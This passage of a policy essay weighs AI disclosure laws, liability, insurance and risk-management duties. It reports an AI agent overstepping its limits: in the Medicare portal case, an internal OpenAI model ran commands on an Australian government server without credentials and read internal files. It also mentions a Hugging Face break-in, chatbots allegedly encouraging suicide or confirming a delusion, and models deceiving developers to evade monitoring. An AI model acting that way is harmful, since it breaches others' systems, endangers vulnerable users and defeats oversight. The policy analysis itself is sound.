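3. They have some power over the developer, for example to fine it, sue it or stop buying from it.
4. The developer changes course, perhaps by adding a safeguard or withdrawing the model.

If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, all four steps succeed about 41% of the time. A legislature that keeps asking for more documents is working only on the first step, and making that step certain would raise the figure only to 51%.

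A developer can also change course before it discloses anything. A manager who has to publish a risk assessment next month may prefer to fix a fault rather than describe it. This can happen even if hardly anyone reads the assessment, as long as the manager thinks someone might.

Both routes assume that the developer knows about the danger. A company can't report a danger it never looked for, and if honest reports lead to punishment, it has a reason not to look. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 plan for a federal law from the American advocacy group ARI, would therefore punish knowingly false statements but never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

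### Government, the public and other developers

Governments can demand information that a company would never publish, and they have the strongest powers to act on it. But the results depend on whether the agency has competent staff and is willing to use its powers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) treats registration and reporting as one of three things that regulation needs, alongside safety standards and ways to enforce those standards. Without standards and enforcement, officials may learn about a danger and be unable to do anything.

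Publishing the information lets customers, investors, journalists and independent researchers examine it, and they may notice what officials miss or ignore. But they have less power than officials, and some information is too dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how a model helps with pathogens would also help terrorists.

Disclosure can also warn other developers of faults that their own models may well share, since they train similar models in similar ways. American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to a system run by NASA since 1976, and airlines learn from each other's mistakes this way. AI companies have more to lose by sharing, because a description of a new capability may help a rival to copy it.

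### Evidence from pollution, software and tap water

The best-known test of public disclosure is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures, but the rule doesn't require any factory to release less.

Investors reacted to the first figures in 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the figures came out, compared with what the wider market would have predicted. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Shareholders evidently had the power that the third step requires.

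Reported releases fell by about 45% over the first decade, but some of the fall may not be real. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts may have come from factories dropping below these thresholds. If the same were true nationally, the actual fall could be as small as 27%. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) and found that the readings didn't always match large reported reductions. Other pollution laws also became stricter in these years, so any real reduction can't be credited to disclosure alone.

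AI safety reports are harder to use than pollution figures. A tonne of benzene means the same thing in every factory's report, so investors could easily rank companies. But two AI developers may test for biological risk in different ways and describe the results in different words, and no public monitor can check what they say.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that mandated disclosure usually works. They consider rules meant to help people make complex and unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. They argue that most people don't read the documents, that many who do can't understand them, and that each new disclosure competes for attention with the others. Lawmakers keep requiring more because disclosure looks cheap and offends almost nobody. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen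 later tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

This is a strong reason not to expect ordinary users of a chatbot to read its developer's safety framework, but it applies less to an agency whose staff read such documents as part of their job. Even disclosure to consumers can work if companies anticipate a bad reaction. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, during which larger suppliers had to start mailing their customers an annual report on water quality. They estimate that the rule reduced these suppliers' violations by 30 to 44%. Households can't easily switch to another water supplier and probably didn't all read the report, so the suppliers may have reduced violations just to avoid embarrassment.

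### Hadfield's register of frontier models

The registry that Hadfield proposed with Cuéllar and O'Reilly would rely on the government as its only reader. Her argument is that states can't regulate what they can't see, which is why they keep registers of land, companies, cars and pesticides. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, its developer would have to tell the government:

- how much compute and data it used in training, and how many parameters the model has
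- what kinds of data it used and where they came from
- which tests it has run on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks

Developers wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard, but they would face penalties for fraud or for omitting information. The filings would be confidential, as tax returns are. Officials who saw every developer's filing could build expertise and advise on whether further rules were necessary.

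Commercial buyers would do much of the enforcement. A business that bought access to a model without checking that it had a valid registration would face a penalty, just as an employer can for not checking that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted customers in the country.

The buyers' duty also lets the government stop law-abiding businesses from using a model by suspending its registration. The suspension could take effect almost at once if customers' software checked the registration every time it sent the model a request. Hadfield suggests that this power could be useful when one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others haven't yet tested for.

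The off-switch gives officials a power to act that many disclosure rules lack, but it also makes the registry more than a condition on information, because an official who suspends a model has to decide which risks are unacceptable. Someone also has to write down the grounds for the decision so that it can survive in court. Officials might also hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of businesses relied on.

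The switch would not work on some dangerous models. A terrorist group with a downloaded copy wouldn't consult the register. Developers would register the models they wanted to deploy, so a model kept inside the company might not appear there. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check that downloaded weights are registered before using them internally.

### What California and New York require

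California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act, which isn't in force yet, both combine public and confidential disclosure. The table follows the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

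| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Review it yearly and publish major changes within 30 days | The same |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | By the day of release | The same |
| Send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
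| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| File a disclosure statement about the company | No such duty | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, then at least every two years |
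| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer's report on a new model has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they have to explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Both laws punish a developer that breaks its own framework. Neither requires the framework to be good, and ARI complains that a company can comply with these laws while setting itself inadequate standards.

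New York's disclosure statement resembles Hadfield's registry, but it identifies a company instead of a model. It lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and three contacts, and contains nothing about compute, data or tests. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Its customers have no duty to check whether it has filed, so the filing requirement provides no way to stop a model's use.

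Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights, if someone is hurt or killed
- loss of control of a model, if someone is hurt or killed
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

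Only the last of these lets officials learn from a near miss. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original bill had higher penalties, of $10 million and $30 million. The current maximum for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

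### The record so far

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through an online portal run by Cal OES, California's emergency services agency. The agency's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

The published documents have already allowed outsiders to check one company's conduct. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that the framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act independently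 for long periods. Publication does not ensure enforcement, because only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a vaguely worded framework makes such a case harder to win.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to send developers of general-purpose models binding requests for information and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These requests are more flexible than a reporting form because they can cover matters that legislators didn't think to list, but officials first have to know what to ask about.

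### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the model first tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands, without an account or password, on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

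| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
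| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 93 |

The four steps describe most of what went wrong after August. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports, and it also attracted hoaxes. The agency then rated the incident low-impact, and news of it took nine days to reach the national officials responsible for AI safety and cybersecurity, who had no AI safety law to enforce.

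A reporting deadline normally starts when the company discovers the incident, so it could have shortened only the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September. The next table shows what each rule would have achieved if it had applied, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Would it cover the breach? | Latest date for a report | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | 14 |
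| RAISE Act, final version | Probably not | 15 August | 26 |
| RAISE Act, original version | Arguably | 15 August | 26 |
| Australian proposal | Yes | Not yet decided | At most 29 |

The American laws fail mainly because their definitions exclude this incident, in which nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the agent got around the portal's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The agent's behaviour arguably fits that description, though OpenAI could have replied that reading health statistics doesn't suggest a model could cause critical harm.

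The report would also have gone to the wrong place. Services Australia needed the warning most, because only it could fix the portal. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's final law allows its office to inform "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's, but doesn't require it to.

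The rule that would have helped most is a duty to tell the owner of the affected system, and the owner's government, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an agent got in without permission. The duty shouldn't depend on how much harm the agent did. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

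New York's deadline wouldn't depend on a full investigation, because the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, and the developer can amend its report later. If the agency had taken as long to respond as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September.

Even 72 hours may be slow for a warning about a security flaw. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between a flaw's detection and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But telling the public that quickly could do harm, since attackers would learn of the flaw before its owner had fixed it. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without the agency's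 agreement. OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework, published six days after its email, also puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track".

No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 55 days, the longest part of the delay, because OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through billions of agent runs. Shortening that period would require a duty to monitor agents while they work, which is a form of risk management. Hadfield's separate proposal to register AI agents might also help. If every agent had to carry an identity traceable to a responsible company, a website could turn away agents without one, and its owner could trace a suspicious visitor without waiting for the developer to report the breach. Services Australia would still have had to notice the intrusion, and an agent that can break into a server might also hide its identity.

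In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Such reporting would cover the breach without anyone having to prove harm. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review set no reporting rule or start date.

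The government also plans a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties, which would supply the missing power to act. HeadTopics reports that companies are likely to get some protection from penalties if they report in time. That would encourage them to report what they find, but a company that expects no penalty for a breach has less reason to prevent one. A sensible compromise would protect a company from punishment for an unexpected fault that it reports, but not for ignoring the fault afterwards.

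## Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay the people it harms, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to prevent the harm. A fine for failing to report an incident goes to the government instead.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, which is the usual rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, as the economist Steven Shavell explains in *liability for accidents* (2008).

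Product liability covers harm from defective products. Under strict product liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Much then depends on how safe a court decides the product should have been, because that determines whether it was defective.

Suppose a developer spends *x* on care, and an accident has probability *p*(*x*) and would do harm *h*. The best amount of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the care and the harm, so it minimises the same sum. It will buy a $1 million filter that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%, because the filter saves $2 million in expected damages, but it won't buy a second $1 million filter that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, because that saves only $0.5 million.

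Under a negligence rule, a developer makes the same choice as under strict liability if the court requires the right amount of care, since meeting the standard costs less than being liable. But the court then has to know what the right amount was and how much care the developer took. Under strict liability, it only has to know who caused the harm and how much harm there was.

Negligence also does less than strict liability to limit how often people do something dangerous. A developer that always meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding how many models to release.

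### Should frontier developers be strictly liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks frontier AI developers should have to pay for harm their models cause even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which the law already treats this way. He also argues that negligence claims fail when a model does something nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court can't point to a precaution the developer should have taken.

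Ketan Ramakrishnan, who proposed entity-based regulation with Ball, defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that releasing a model can itself be careless, and that a developer who told a jury it had no way to make its model safe would risk punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all of a model's harms but receive only part of its benefits. Suppose it must decide how freely a model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer pays whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, because it earns little from the people the answers help. Weil would subsidise beneficial AI to correct for this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision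 about medicine, since the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered.

One compromise is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. If carrying out a cyberattack counts, a court would also have to decide whether finding software flaws counts, even though defenders need to find them too. His objection is weaker for pathogen design, because most people with a good reason to do it work in laboratories that a developer could identify.

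### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better controls a risk.

| Criterion | When it favours liability | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than the regulator | Developers know their models best, but governments may know more about terrorists and pathogens |
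| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm it might do | True of ordinary accidents but not of catastrophes |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and will sue | Doubtful if the harm is widespread or the attacker used a downloaded model |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts seldom have to act | Cheap until something happens, then very expensive |

According to Shavell, several estimates put the legal and other costs of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Insurance would compensate people more cheaply, so the case for liability depends largely on whether it prevents harm.

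*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) assumes that the regulator can't tell which companies are most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard demands too much care from the safest companies and too little from the most dangerous. Liability lets each company adjust its care to its own risk, but companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

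In this model, combining regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need with regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough or companies' assets are small enough, liability no longer leads any company to exceed the standard, and regulation alone does just as well.

### A harm larger than the company

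Shavell writes the developer's expected cost as

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min{*h*, *y*}.

Here *y* is the value of the developer's assets and *q* is the chance that it has to pay after causing harm. The developer can't pay more than it owns, so it counts the smaller of the harm and its assets.

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and the developer has $50 billion in assets.

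| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Developer's expected damages | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.45 billion |
| The same if half of lawsuits fail | $0.25 billion | $0.025 billion | $0.225 billion |

The precaution is worth far more to society than it costs, but the developer doesn't take it because doing so would cost $2 billion and save the developer only $0.45 billion. The developer would need about $222 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. A few technology companies are worth more than that, but a parent company normally doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts.

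Raising damages doesn't deter a developer further if it already couldn't pay for the catastrophe it might cause. Economists usually recommend higher damages when some lawsuits fail. If half fail, for example, courts can double the damages in the other half. But a company that can't pay $1 trillion loses no more by owing $2 trillion, and it has no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion catastrophe to a $10 trillion one.

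Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule can help with this problem, because a careful developer may escape liability and keep all its assets. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
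|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if courts treat that as reasonable care, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer goes back to the basic one and risks bankruptcy. Negligence therefore leads to a better outcome in this example only if courts require less than the ideal amount of care. In the $1 trillion example, negligence makes almost no difference, since complying costs $2 billion and avoids only $0.5 billion in expected damages.

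### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. A developer might be unable to pay for an actual catastrophe, so these damages would make it pay for that risk beforehand, while a court can still collect.

In the example above, the expected harm that the developer could not pay for is 1% of $950 billion, or $9.5 billion. Suppose the same fault also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident, and the precaution makes both events ten times less likely. An award of $19 billion for the small accident would cover that expected harm, because half of $19 billion is $9.5 billion. The developer can pay this award, so the precaution now saves it about $9 billion in expected damages.

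The scheme works much less well if small accidents are rare. If the chance of a small accident is only 2%, the award would have to be $475 billion, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion of it. The precaution would then save about $1.35 billion, which is less than it costs. Weil concedes that his scheme wouldn't work very well if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. With the 50% figure, a filter that stopped nine out of ten small accidents would save the developer more than $8 billion even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same. Weil responds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the award should depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

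That answer makes the court's job harder. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could be the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. A court would have to estimate how likely similar agents were to cause a catastrophe, how much damage they would do, and which precautions would have prevented both the break-in and the catastrophe. Experts disagree about all of these, so the award could easily be ten times too high or too low.

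American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident caused $100 million in damage, a $19 billion award would be 190 times the loss. A company facing such an award would have a strong reason to hide near misses, the events regulators most need to hear about.

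### Compulsory insurance

According to Harvard College (2026), Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance makes more money available to victims. It can also make developers more careful, but only if the insurer can tell how careful they are. The insurer then charges careless developers more and acts somewhat like a private inspector. If it can't tell, every developer pays the same premium, and being careful saves them no money. Full cover can even make a developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for the developer's mistakes.

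In the $1 trillion example, a developer would need about $172 billion of cover on top of its own assets before the $2 billion precaution paid for itself. Private insurers can't provide that much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market without exceeding it. With $30 billion of cover, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer only $0.72 billion combined.

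*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen by then. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have taken on risks they never priced. Some insurers want to avoid this, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

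*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes attacks with biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure as almost uninsurable. It also expects insurers to keep struggling to price the criminal misuse of AI, as they have with cyberattacks. Cyber insurance is the closest existing market, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, doubts that it is a great success. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, he would still like safer developers to pay lower premiums, as one of several incentives.

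Compulsory insurance is most promising for accidents that are frequent and small enough for insurers to learn from, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Insurers have no claims from which to calculate a premium for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry has to pay. Operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that.

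A similar cap for AI would weaken the incentive to be careful. In the $1 trillion example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the saving from the precaution to $0.14 billion, and even that would be spread across the industry. The cap could still help compensate people quickly after a moderate accident.

The shared fund is better than the cap because operators who have to pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. Suppose five developers each promised $50 billion towards any catastrophe that one of them caused. One developer's precaution would then save the group $2.25 billion, slightly more than it costs. The other four would have a reason to insist on it, or even to help pay for it.

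The nuclear industry is an imperfect model for AI. It can spread the cost over more than 90 reactors, while a fund for frontier AI would rely on a few companies, and one catastrophe could bankrupt them all. Competition law might also limit how far rivals could police each other. American reactors also need a government licence, so nobody relies on liability alone to keep them safe.

### European law

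The European Union tried to reform both negligence and product liability. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused their harm. The Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's law.

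The new Product Liability Directive survived and is due to apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if customers only use it online, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers and are strictly liable for defects. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says the directive removes all the old financial caps. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for people harmed by chatbots.

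Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm (Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists the conditions). A safety rule for AI models could therefore help victims win lawsuits and help regulators impose fines.

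The directive has large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable. It also applies only to products on the market or in service, which probably excludes models a developer is still testing internally, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

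Member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still hadn't published one by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

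### American cases and bills

Ramakrishnan says negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. No state court has settled whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, strict product liability doesn't apply.

The best-known cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead and accepted that the app could be a product. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no higher court reviewed the judge's view.

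In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself and that OpenAI rushed the model's release over the objections of its safety staff. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Others filed at least seven more suits against the company on one day in November 2025. A month later, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him.

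These cases are much easier to bring than a case about a pandemic because they have identifiable victims and records of what the model wrote. But ordinary negligence law provides little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to AI behaviour that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone.

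Legislators are pulling in both directions.

| Law or bill | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Enacted in 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots | Enacted in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Would let people sue developers under federal rules based on product liability | Introduced in Congress in 2025 |
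| RISE Act | Would protect developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they publish certain technical documents | Introduced in Congress in 2025 |

Other proposals would give developers legal protection in return for certification by a private body. The four measures in the table change who can sue and what a plaintiff has to prove, but not how much a developer can pay, so none of them solves the problem of limited assets.

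### A bioweapon made with a model's help

If a terrorist group used a model to start an epidemic, the harm could easily exceed the developer's assets. Victims would also find it hard to win in court.

The first obstacle to holding a developer liable for a crime committed with its model is that someone else committed the crime. A developer can sometimes be liable for negligently enabling a crime it could have foreseen, but courts are cautious about such claims. For example, they have held that car dealers don't have to check whether a customer has a driving licence. Some people in the AI industry think developers should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan disagrees, but he doesn't think they should be liable for every misuse. If a model taught someone to program and that person later became a hacker, he thinks it would be unreasonable to make the developer pay.

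Victims would also have to show that the attack would have failed without the model. Civil courts normally ask whether this is more likely than not. In the earlier invented example, a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI and a 3 in 1,000 chance with the model. If an attack succeeds, there is a two in three chance that the model made the difference, which is enough. But if the model raises the group's chance of success only to 1.8 in 1,000, the chance that it made the difference is 44%, and the victims lose unless they have other evidence, such as a record of the group's conversations. A developer might therefore owe nothing even if its model made attacks 80% more likely to succeed, which would clearly breach Hadfield's standard.

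Such records may not exist if the group ran a downloaded model on its own computers. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish a model's weights, because victims will find it harder to prove which model an attacker used. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury may decide that publishing the weights was careless. Liability can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities, because the results could become evidence against them.

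Suppose the epidemic does $1 trillion of harm, the developer has $50 billion, and only one lawsuit in ten would succeed. A precaution that cut the chance of the epidemic from 1% to 0.1% would be worth $9 billion to society but would save the developer only $45 million. The developer might still save money by taking cheap precautions, such as blocking the most obviously dangerous requests, but might lose money on more expensive ones, such as vetting every customer who wants help with advanced virology.

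To strengthen the incentive, Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent experts to look for the risk. Directors who can ignore losses beyond the company's assets may still care about losing their own assets. He also suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. But he doubts that these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed.

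## Duties to manage risk

Governments could use management-based regulation to impose the duties that Ramakrishnan now recommends. This kind of regulation makes companies plan for their own risks but lets them choose the precautions. Governments already regulate food, chemicals, mines and railways this way, because the sites differ too much for one list of precautions to suit them all.

### The argument for leashes

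Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, want the law to make companies keep supervising their AI systems. They think the "guardrails" on AI that politicians often call for are the wrong metaphor, because a guardrail stands beside a known road and works without anyone watching it. They prefer a leash, which lets a dog wander but protects the neighbours only while someone holds it.

Their case begins with how varied AI is. Companies use it to drive cars, read medical scans and recommend videos. The models also differ internally, and small changes to their design or training data can greatly alter the results. The harms vary too. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep a list of over 1,000 risks. Regulation depends on generalising,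 which is difficult when AI systems have so little in common.

AI also changes quickly, so a standard that suits this year's products may not suit next year's. Developers reconfigure their models and train them on new data, and users keep finding new uses for them.

A regulator who writes a fixed rule has to know which action or result is right, but companies usually know more about their own systems than the regulator does. Suppose a law bans developers from using any data about race. A model can still learn from postcodes to discriminate by race, and the ban may stop the developer from finding out. Fixed rules can also block useful discoveries nobody foresaw.

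Coglianese and Crum conclude that the law should specify a process for managing risk. A company would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it after release and keep records that an auditor could examine. The requirements would be stricter for more dangerous systems, such as a robotic pizza delivery car that could run someone over, than for a film recommender that would only lose customers if it failed. If a type of system had caused problems before, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring or require the company to get its plan approved.

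Their "guardrails" include both fixed levels of performance and fixed designs, which the National Academies call micro-ends and micro-means rules. Their argument is therefore against most specified outcomes as well as most detailed instructions, except where a risk is easy to define. For example, rules could require AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes, or require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

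These exceptions weaken the argument as applied to frontier AI. Most of the examples involve ordinary products, and a government worried about catastrophes doesn't need a rule for each of 1,000 risks. Hadfield's biorisk outcome covers a single harm. Coglianese and Crum could reply that a general-purpose model might contribute to that harm in many ways, which an outside regulator would struggle to monitor. That is a good reason to require risk management as well as the outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome is useless.

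Developers know more than regulators about the risks of their systems, but they may still know too little. OpenAI, for example, took 55 days to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. The company that knows most about a risk may also have the strongest incentive to play it down.

Human supervision can also fail, as it did in the Arizona crash. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but couldn't tell what she was. The human driver who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night, but a plan that relies on human attention also has to check that people are paying attention.

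### Evidence from factories and fruit juice

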